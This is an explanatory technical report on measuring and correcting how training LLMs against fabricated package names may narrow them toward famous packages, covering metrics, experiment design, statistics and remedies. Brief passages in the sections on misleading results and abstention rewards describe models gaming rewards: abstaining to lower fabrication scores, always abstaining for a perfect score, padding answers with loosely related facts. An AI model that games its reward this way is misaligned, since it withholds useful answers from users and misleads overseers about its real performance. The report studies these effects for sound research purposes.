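Researchers who trained models against fabricated package names already had most of what they needed to measure narrowing. For example, if Spracklen and colleagues had recorded each real package's downloads in *LLM Ghostbusters*, they could have calculated the tail share before and after training. Comparing the two wouldn't by itself show whether the penalty caused a change or whether users were worse off.

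### What to count

Suppose N answers from a model contain F mentions of famous names, O of obscure real names and X of fabricated ones. Let xᵢ be the number of times the model gave real name i, and pᵢ that number as a share of all mentions of real names. The catalog, such as a registry, lists all n real items the model could have named.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate per name | X / (F + O + X) | Whether the model still names much at all |
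| Fabrication rate per answer | Answers with a fabricated name / N | How many names each answer contains, and whether abstention explains a fall |
| Abstention rate | Answers with no name / N | Whether the model could have given a good name |
| Tail share among real names | O / (F + O) | Variety, and fit to the request |
| Distinct names | Number of real names with xᵢ above 0 | How often each one appears |
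| Catalog coverage | Distinct names / n | How often each one appears, and whether the missing items would suit any request |
| Gini coefficient | Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ), numbering items from least to most mentioned | Which items get the mentions |
| Effective number of names | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | Whether the names are famous or obscure |
| Fit to the request | 2 × names on a reference list / (names given + length of the list) | Good names missing from the list |

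Fabrication rates also depend on how researchers average them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, report that a small Qwen model fabricated 63.1% of the Rust packages it named. When they averaged the rates for each prompt instead, the result was 39.8%, because the longest lists contained a large share of the fabricated names. This average also gives an answer with no packages a rate of zero, the same as an answer with only real ones.

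A researcher who reports only the final answers after retries can miss how often a model abstained. The physicist test by Espín-Noboa and Méndez allowed up to three attempts per request. The open models refused more often than the proprietary ones, but they still produced usable lists more often in the end.

Counting distinct names gives a name that appears once the same weight as one that appears constantly. If a model gives one package 97 times and three others once each, it has named four packages, but the effective number is only 1.18. Both figures belong to a family called Hill numbers, which *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes:

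(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Setting q to 0 gives the number of distinct names, and letting q approach 1 gives the effective number. Larger values give rare names less weight. At q = 2, the result in the example is 1.06, so the three rare packages hardly count. Someone checking whether obscure names have disappeared should therefore also report lower values of q.

The number of distinct names also grows with the sample, and asking two models the same number of questions doesn't make their counts comparable. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of variety in models' factual claims, points out that one model may have many more rare claims than another. It corrects for this using the numbers of claims that appear exactly once and exactly twice. A simpler version uses only the names that appear once. If they make up 200 of 1,000 mentions, names already in the sample would account for an estimated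 80% of the model's further mentions. A researcher can compare two models at the sample sizes where each reaches the same percentage.

The Gini coefficient is 0 if a model names every item equally often, and approaches 1 if nearly all mentions go to one item in a large catalog. If four packages get 0, 0, 10 and 90 mentions, it is 0.7, whether the package with 90 is famous or obscure. In a large catalog, it is usually close to 1 even before training, because most items get no mentions. When Li and colleagues trained a recommender on the full score from a collaborative filter, the number of different beauty products it ranked first fell by 36%, but the Gini coefficient of its top-ten lists rose only from 0.916 to 0.947. Catalog coverage is usually close to 0 in a large catalog. A model that named 1,000 different Python packages would cover about 0.1% of the 857,000 names that Churilov counted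 on PyPI.

To measure fit, Djire and colleagues wrote each prompt from the description of a real package, then compared the model's answer with a reference list of that package and the ones with the most similar descriptions. If a model gives four packages and two are on a list of five, it scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 5) = 0.44. An answer with no packages scores zero, so a model can't raise its score by declining to name any. The score depends heavily on the list's length. Extending the list from one package to ten lowered the average from 15.5 to 4.3 out of 100, because the models found only a small fraction of the longer list.

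A similar description doesn't guarantee that a package works, so Djire and colleagues also had each model write code with the packages it had recommended, and counted how many it used. This test is more practical, but models may more often use packages that were common in their training data, which would favor famous ones.

### Why a rise in average popularity proves nothing by itself

The simplest test would be to compare the average downloads of the packages a model names before and after training. But if researchers count fabricated names as having no downloads, training the model to stop producing them raises the average even if it names the same real packages as before, as with the invented restaurants in the recommender experiment.

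Average downloads can mislead even when fabricated names are left out, because a few enormously popular packages can determine the average. Suppose a model names 100 real packages before training, 80 with a million downloads each and 20 with a thousand each. After training, it names 69 with a million, 30 with a thousand and one with 500 million. The average rises from about 0.8 million to 5.7 million, although the share of packages in the tail also rises, from 20% to 30%.

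Lichtenberg and colleagues found that film ratings are so unevenly distributed that averages of the raw counts may never stabilize, however much data one collects. They recommend averaging the logarithms of the counts instead. In the package example, the average base-10 logarithm falls from 5.40 to 5.13, which correctly shows a shift toward less popular packages.

Even the average logarithm can rise for good reasons. A model may have replaced an obscure package that didn't fit the request with a famous one that did. Lichtenberg and colleagues don't object to popular recommendations that are more relevant to the user. The average can also rise because the model has stopped answering niche requests, even if its choices on other requests haven't changed.

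### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A better test trains two copies of one open model with the same prompts, number of updates, learning rate and KL penalty. Both copies get a reward for answers in the right format, but only one gets a fabrication penalty. The other is the control, so nothing in its reward should depend on whether a name exists.

The control is necessary because training can narrow a model's choices whatever the reward. Li and colleagues trained a model with random rewards, using a second way of encoding products. It started with 463 different first choices for sports products and had about 460 after training at the two lower learning rates, but only 356 at the highest. Without a control, a researcher might blame a fall like this on the penalty. Training runs also vary by chance, so researchers should repeat each one several times with different random seeds.

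The filtered model provides a third comparison and needs no training, because researchers can calculate it prompt by prompt from the original model's answers.

Researchers should choose the popularity groups before training, using downloads or citations from a single date. Otherwise they could try several boundaries between famous and obscure and report the one that gives the result they expected. Before checking whether invented names had been registered, Churilov similarly wrote down the definitions and the main test, and then logged every later change.

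The prompts matter as much as the training. Djire and colleagues based theirs on the 1,000 most popular packages in each language, so their test, like the earlier package experiments, would barely detect a loss of obscure names. To avoid this, researchers could pick little-used packages at random from those released before the model's training data ends. They would write prompts that describe each package's job without naming it, and ask developers to confirm that no well-known package does that job equally well. The test should also include prompts whose best answer is a famous package, to catch a model that names obscure packages indiscriminately.

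New prompts are also less likely to be in a model's training data. Churilov notes that the widely used prompts from the 2024 package study have been public since January 2025 and newer models may have trained on them, which could make fabrication look rarer than it is.

Each prompt needs many answers, because a name with a 1% probability will be missing from a set of 100 answers 37% of the time. Researchers should use the same temperature that users would have, since at a temperature of zero a model gives only its most likely answer, hiding most of the rarer names. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behavior under study.

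Researchers with access to the model's weights can calculate the probability of a particular name directly, even if it never appears in a sample. They can then test more precisely whether penalties only remove invented names. In that ideal case, all the real answers to a request would become more likely by the same factor. If the famous names doubled in probability while the obscure ones halved, the model's answers to that request would have narrowed.

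The three views predict different results:

- If penalties only remove invented names, the penalized model's tail share should match that of the filtered model.
- If penalties narrow models, it should fall below both the filtered model's and the control's. An equal fall in both trained copies would point to training in general.
- If well-known defaults are the better result, answers should fit requests at least as well after the tail share falls. Famous answers to prompts that only an obscure package can satisfy would count against this view.

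### A worked audit

In this invented example, researchers ask each model 200 questions and collect ten answers to each question. Each answer contains one name, which makes 2,000 names per model.

| Model | Famous | Obscure but real | Fabricated | Tail share among real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,400 | 300 | 300 | 17.6% |
| Control | 1,450 | 250 | 300 | 14.7% |
| Penalized | 1,780 | 180 | 40 | 9.2% |

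The penalty cut fabricated names from 15% of the total to 2%, as intended, but the tail share also fell by 8.5 percentage points. The control's tail share fell by 2.9 points without any penalty, so that part of the drop is general narrowing from training. The penalty accounts for the remaining 5.5 points (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

Removing inventions alone can't explain the fall in obscure names. If the penalized model's 1,960 real names had kept the original proportions, about 346 would have been obscure instead of 180.

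The true fall in tail share could be larger. Suppose half of the prompts are common requests, for which the original model gave 900 famous names, 50 obscure ones and 50 fabricated ones. The other half are niche requests, for which it gave 500, 250 and 250 respectively. After filtering, the tail share is 5.3% for common requests and 33.3% for niche ones. The filtered model answers both kinds equally often, so its overall tail share is 19.3%. The pooled figure is lower, at 17.6%, because filtering removes more names from niche requests and so gives them less weight.

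The penalized model's tail share is down 10.1 points when measured from 19.3%. The control still invents 300 names, so the same problem affects the comparison between the two trained models. Researchers should therefore also calculate the tail share for each prompt and average the results.

They then need to estimate how much of the 5.5-point effect could be chance. Treating every name as an independent observation gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 7.6 points. But ten answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so they contain less information than answers to ten different prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives a standard correction for the variance:

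1 + ρ × (answers per prompt − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, ten answers per prompt make the variance 5.5 times as large, and the interval widens to roughly 0.6 to 10.5 points. Miller found a similar effect when reanalyzing a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

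Giving both models the same prompts recovers some precision, because a prompt that produces obscure names from one model will often do so from the other. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the interval would narrow to about 2.0 to 9.1 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing prompts at random, together with all their answers. Researchers could recalculate the tail shares for each draw and see how much the difference varies.

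More answers per prompt help only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to every question reduces the variance by a third, but unlimited answers would reduce it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. This audit's 200 prompts are at the low end of that range, and quadrupling the number of prompts would roughly halve the width of the interval.

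### How results can mislead

A model that abstains from naming packages can appear to have improved, as in the fine-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues. They also tested ROME, a method for editing single facts in a model, on Llama-3.1. The share of answers with a fabricated package fell from 83.2% to 15.9%, but the share with a real package also fell, from 81.5% to 1.1%. Of the few names that remained, 43% were fabricated, the same as before. Publishing the abstention rate along with the fabrication rates per answer and per name would reveal this failure.

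Another mistake is to treat popularity as quality. In the worked audit, the penalized model gave 70 fewer obscure names than the control, but this harmed users only if those names were good answers. The prompts with a known obscure answer can test this. If the control gave the right package on 45% of those prompts and the penalized model on only 30%, the penalty removed useful names. If both scored 45%, the lost names were probably poor matches.

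Errors in the registry check can change which method looks better. Python's built-in modules, such as os and math, aren't listed on PyPI, so a simple lookup counts them as fabricated. Djire and colleagues found that this error raised measured fabrication rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. It made always choosing the most likely next word appear to produce fewer fabrications (27.4%) than having models revise their own answers (28.4%). After correction, the rates were 19.3% and 19.0%, so revision produced slightly fewer. The registry can also change during a before-and-after test if someone registers an invented name between the two runs, so researchers should check both runs against the same saved list.

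With only one answer per prompt, a researcher can't measure how much variety each user would see. Suppose one model picks at random from the same ten suitable packages, each equally likely, for every prompt, while another always gives the same package for a given prompt but a different one for each of ten prompts. With one answer to each of the ten prompts, the second model would give ten distinct names and the first only six or seven on average, so the less varied model would appear more varied. Krishna and colleagues repeated each request five times to reduce the influence of odd answers, though measuring rare names would take many more repetitions.

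Comparisons between different companies' models also usually include too few models. The 2024 package study, for example, compared only 16. For a claim about models in general, each model counts as one observation, however many prompts it answers. According to *GYROval*, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 models, and the usual minimum for such methods is about 50.

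## How to correct the shift

Developers can try to correct narrowing by changing the training objective, the reward, or what happens when someone uses the model. Most experiments on these remedies involve proofs, puzzles or factual questions, so they are indirect evidence of whether the remedies work for obscure package names.

### Training toward the filtered model

The filtered model keeps real names in their original proportions, so one remedy is to train toward it directly. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) do this for mathematical proofs in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Their method reduces the distance between the trained model and the filtered one, and the result depends on the distance measure they use.

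Let p be the filtered model's distribution and q the trained model's. KL(q ‖ p) averages log(q(y)/p(y)) over the trained model's own answers. It becomes infinite if q gives any probability to a fabricated name, but leaving out a real name raises it only slightly, because the average includes only names the trained model gives. Researchers call this objective mode-seeking because minimizing it can leave a model with only a few common answers.

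KL(p ‖ q) instead averages log(p(y)/q(y)) over the filtered model's answers. It is mass-covering because it becomes infinite if q gives no probability to a real name that the filtered model includes, but increases only a little if q produces a few fabricated names. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of distances with a parameter α. The distance is mass-covering when α is 0 and shifts toward mode-seeking as α approaches 1.

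Suppose the filtered model gives a famous name 75% of the time and an obscure one 25%. A broad trained model gives the famous name 66% of the time, the obscure one 22% and fabricated names 12%. A narrow trained model gives the famous name 97% of the time, the obscure one 1% and fabricated names 2%. The table shows each trained model's distance from the filtered model.

| α | Broad model | Narrow model |
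|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 12.0 | 2.2 |

At α = 0 and 0.5, the broad model is closer to the filtered model, even though it invents six times as many names as the narrow model. At α = 0.9 and above, the narrow model is closer. A model that matched the filtered one exactly would be best at every α, so the choice of α matters when training doesn't produce an exact match.

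In training, the model gets a reward of −1 for a fabricated name and (p(y)/q(y))^(1 − α) − 1, capped at 10, for a real one. Here p(y) is the name's probability under the filtered model, and q(y) is its probability under the model being trained. The reward for a real name is therefore larger when the model gives it less often than the filtered model would. If an obscure name's probability has fallen to a quarter of what it is under the filtered model, the reward is about 1.8 at α = 0.25 but almost zero at α = 0.999.

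Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They tested it on 200 new problems.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| The same with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
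| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Standard reinforcement learning made single attempts much more reliable, but within 256 attempts the model solved 11 fewer problems than before training. At α = 0.25, the model improved less on single attempts but solved the most problems overall. It solved only four more than the original model, which could be chance. A strong KL penalty did nearly as well and is simpler to add.

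Each proof also cites existing theorems by name, which is similar to naming packages. The effective number of different theorems cited per problem fell from about 63 in the original model to 13 after standard reinforcement learning, but only to 48 at α = 0.25. These counts include failed proofs, so part of the fall may come from removing errors.

A low α leads to more wrong answers, which for package names means more fabricated names for attackers to register. Training at a low α was also unstable without the cap on rewards. The researchers tested the method on only one task and one original model.

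Fine-tuning a model on its own checked answers is also mass-covering. It samples answers from the original model, deletes the fabricated ones and raises the average of log q(y) over the rest. Those remaining answers are a sample from p, and

average of −log q(y) = KL(p ‖ q) + a term that doesn't depend on q

Raising the average log-probability therefore reduces KL(p ‖ q), the same distance as at α = 0. But a fixed set of samples can miss rare names, and a model can overfit to it. Kruszewski and colleagues avoid a fixed set by drawing new answers throughout training. The result also requires the answers to come from the model itself, and most of those that Spracklen and colleagues used did not.

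### Extra reward for rare real names

A developer can also keep standard reinforcement learning but give rare correct answers a larger reward. Sinha and colleagues' version, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the sampled group. If five of eight answers give the same famous name, one gives an obscure real name and two are fabricated, each famous answer receives 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and the obscure one receives 8. Both names receive 8 points in total, so a common name gains no advantage from appearing more often.

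This method greatly increased coverage in the puzzle experiments described earlier. In a molecule design test, it raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 418 to 1,580 under the stricter of two thresholds. The gains vary with the settings, though. On one set of puzzles, coverage ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the cap on the scaled rewards.

In the researchers' analysis, inverse probability scaling makes each answer's final probability proportional to its reward, which doesn't produce the filtered model. If every real name earned 1 point, all real names would end up equally likely, so a request for a plotting tool could return any package in the registry. The method therefore needs a reward for how well the answer fits the request, or a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original.

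Differential Smoothing, from Gai and colleagues, makes a gentler adjustment. A correct answer to which the model gives probability a(y) earns an extra −γ log a(y), where γ sets the size of the bonus. In ideal training with a KL penalty of strength β, the probability of each real name becomes proportional to

a(y)^(1 − γ/β)

Setting γ to zero gives the original proportions, and a larger γ brings the probabilities closer together. The table shows the results of both methods for the earlier request, where one famous name has a probability of 60%, twenty obscure names have 1% each and fabricated names make up the rest. These results assume that training samples every real name and that inverse probability scaling is used without a KL penalty.

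| Method | Tail share among real names |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | 25% |
| Differential Smoothing, γ = β/10 | 33% |
| Differential Smoothing, γ = β/2 | 72% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 95% |

A small bonus could offset a drift toward famous names, while a large one would make the model favor obscure names far more than it originally did. Developers would have to adjust γ while measuring the tail share.

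The bonus for unlikely answers applies only to correct ones, because rewarding every unlikely answer would also reward unusual invented names. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus for unlikely answers of any kind helped only on problems with many solutions.

Compared with standard training, Differential Smoothing raised success rates on mathematics tests by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64. Another comparison allowed 8,192 attempts per problem, so that even very rare solutions could appear. Standard training lowered the share of problems solved by 3.8 points relative to the original model, while Differential Smoothing raised it by 1.6 points.

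Both methods make a checker's errors more harmful. If a rare fabricated name passes the check, inverse probability scaling gives it one of the largest rewards in the group. Differential Smoothing also penalizes rarer wrong answers more heavily, so an obscure real name that the checker rejects would get a large penalty.

### Credit for fit and detail

A reward that counts every real name equally favors famous names, as in the earlier expected-score example. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with factual writing. In an early run, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

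The researchers' solution was a reward with three parts. The first, accuracy, is the number of supported facts divided by one more than the total number of claims. The second, detail, grows with the logarithm of the number of supported facts. The third, relevance, rewards the model when a judge model prefers its answer to the original model's. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these parts and averaged the results over six tests.

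| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported facts per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding accuracy alone produced more facts but less useful answers. Also rewarding detail made the answers even less useful, because the model added general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance corrected this but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

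For package names, a bonus for the number of real packages could encourage a model to list NumPy and other famous libraries on every request. Rewarding packages that fit the task would help more. Developers could test fit by running code that uses the recommended package and checking whether it completes the task. A judge model would take fewer resources, but it might score famous packages higher, which would bring back the original problem.

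### Letting the model abstain

A model that can abstain has an alternative to giving a risky obscure name or a famous one that fits badly. *TruthRL* gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then scores 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above 50%.

The table compares this reward with one that treats abstaining as a wrong answer. The figures are averages over four tests of factual questions, answered without access to search results.

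| Model and training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, abstaining counts as wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, abstaining earns 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abstaining counts as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abstaining earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% |

Scoring abstention as neutral eliminated most wrong answers, but both models gave fewer correct answers than when abstention was scored as wrong. Some of the lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Search results reduced this loss. On one such test, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

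The researchers also tried labeling questions as unanswerable in advance. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, rewarded the model for abstaining. This worked slightly less well than the simple reward, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model changed. Such labels could also make a model withhold rare knowledge. Yang and colleagues got most of their improvement in recall from questions whose correct answers hadn't appeared in 128 samples.

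*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen et al.) gave abstaining the same reward as a correct answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score by always abstaining, and only the KL penalty discouraged this. On PopQA, accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but correct answers fell from about 20.4% to 18.0% of all questions, a loss of roughly one in eight. In one test, a penalty strength of β = 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this.

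Scoring abstention at zero doesn't help if a poorly fitting famous name still earns partial credit. In the earlier example with a penalty of 1, both packages had positive expected scores, so adding an option worth zero doesn't change the best choice. If the famous package fits too badly to be useful and the reward counts it as wrong, the model should name the obscure package when it is 70% sure and abstain when it is 40% sure.

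### Favoring less popular items directly

Developers of recommender systems often correct popularity bias by lowering the scores of popular items, either in the training reward or when ranking the final list. A coding assistant could similarly generate several package suggestions, estimate how well each fits, and subtract w × log₁₀(downloads) from each estimate, where w sets the strength of the penalty. In this invented example, the estimates slightly undervalue a good obscure package.

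| Package | Estimated fit | Downloads | Score with w = 0.02 | Score with w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.70 | 10 million | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Obscure and suitable | 0.65 | 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Obscure and poor | 0.50 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

With no adjustment, the famous package comes first. A small adjustment puts the suitable obscure package first and leaves the poor one last. A larger adjustment also ranks the poor package above the famous one, so the model would choose the poor package whenever no suitable obscure one was available.

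An adjustment like this also creates a security risk, because a package that an attacker has just registered has almost no downloads and so loses the fewest points. Developers should therefore remove very new packages, and those that fail security checks, before adjusting the ranking. Ranking also can't bring back a package that the model no longer generates.

Removing an unfair advantage is safer than rewarding obscurity. Li and colleagues removed one by subtracting each product's average score from the reward.

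Developers can use popularity in a similar way to correct a checker's errors. If the checker accepts famous real names 99% of the time and obscure ones 80% of the time, they can award 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 points for an accepted famous name and 1/0.80 = 1.25 for an accepted obscure one. Both kinds then average 1 point, and the ideal balance between them returns to the original. The correction doesn't work for names the checker always rejects, because they never receive any points.

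### Looking names up at use

Training can't reliably supply a name that the model never learned, but retrieval can. Spracklen and colleagues tested retrieval from only the 20,000 most popular packages, and it lowered DeepSeek Coder's fabrication rate from 16.14% to 12.24%. But if the best match was outside that set, retrieval returned only more popular, less suitable packages, which could worsen the shift toward popular defaults.

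Searching the whole registry would make obscure packages available, but also abandoned and malicious ones. A developer could search everything, remove packages that fail age and security checks, and rank the rest by fit instead of downloads. The test by Spracklen and colleagues doesn't show how much this wider search would help.

Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that the model will use the retrieved information. When Liu and colleagues compared retrieval with PackMonitor, their restricted-decoding system, retrieval lowered DeepSeek Coder's fabrication rate from 8.39% to 5.77% but slightly raised Qwen2.5-Coder's, from 3.25% to 3.33%. PackMonitor used a list of 706,618 Python packages and eliminated fabricated names from the installation commands of all five models tested, though answers took 7% to 28% longer on average.

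PackMonitor didn't change scores on HumanEval, the test of short programs. But HumanEval problems rarely call for installation commands, so the restriction would rarely apply there. The researchers measured fabrication and the number of packages named, but not how popular those packages were or how well they fit the request. When a model begins to write an invented name, PackMonitor forces it to finish with a real one, which may be unrelated to the request.

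Restricted decoding can also change the balance between real names. Suppose a model begins a package name with A or B equally often, and 90% of its A names are fabricated but none of its B names are. Of every 100 names, 5 are real A names and 50 are real B names, so the filtered model gives an A name 5/55, or about 9%, of the time.

PackMonitor checks only whether each piece can still lead to a listed name. Both A and B can, so the model still chooses A half the time, and the restriction then forces it to finish with a real A name. A names make up 50% of the results instead of 9%. The restriction therefore raises the tail share from 9% to 50% if the obscure names begin with A, and lowers it from 91% to 50% if they begin with B.

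Checking complete names avoids this distortion. The assistant lets the model finish a name and looks it up. If the name doesn't exist, the model tries again from the same point. For a single name, this reproduces the filtered model exactly. It takes an average of 1/0.55, or about 1.8, attempts per name in the example, and 2.5 when 60% of names are fabricated. The assistant can abstain after a set number of failures.

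### Matching the remedy to the cause

Before choosing a remedy, developers should test the checker on names they know are real, half of them famous and half obscure. If it rejects more of the obscure ones, they should fix the checker first, because most other remedies depend on it. A mass-covering objective, for example, would train the model toward a filtered model that lacks every name the checker wrongly rejects. For packages, developers can check live registries and use more than one lookup method. For papers, they can leave unresolved references out of the training update instead of counting them as fabricated, though some invented references will then go unpenalized.

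If the checker works well and the original model occasionally gave an obscure name that disappeared during training, a likely cause is that the name was sampled too rarely or that the model drifted toward the leading name. A mass-covering objective, a stronger KL penalty or a small bonus for rare real names may help. Larger groups of answers may also help, because a name with a 1% probability appears in about 47% of groups of 64 but only 7.7% of groups of eight. The larger groups require eight times as many answers.

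If the original model almost never produced the name, even in hundreds of attempts at a detailed request, it may not have learned the name. Training toward the filtered model won't help, because the filtered model almost never produces that name either. A wide search is the better remedy for packages. For local specialists and other names that no registry lists, the model may have to abstain.
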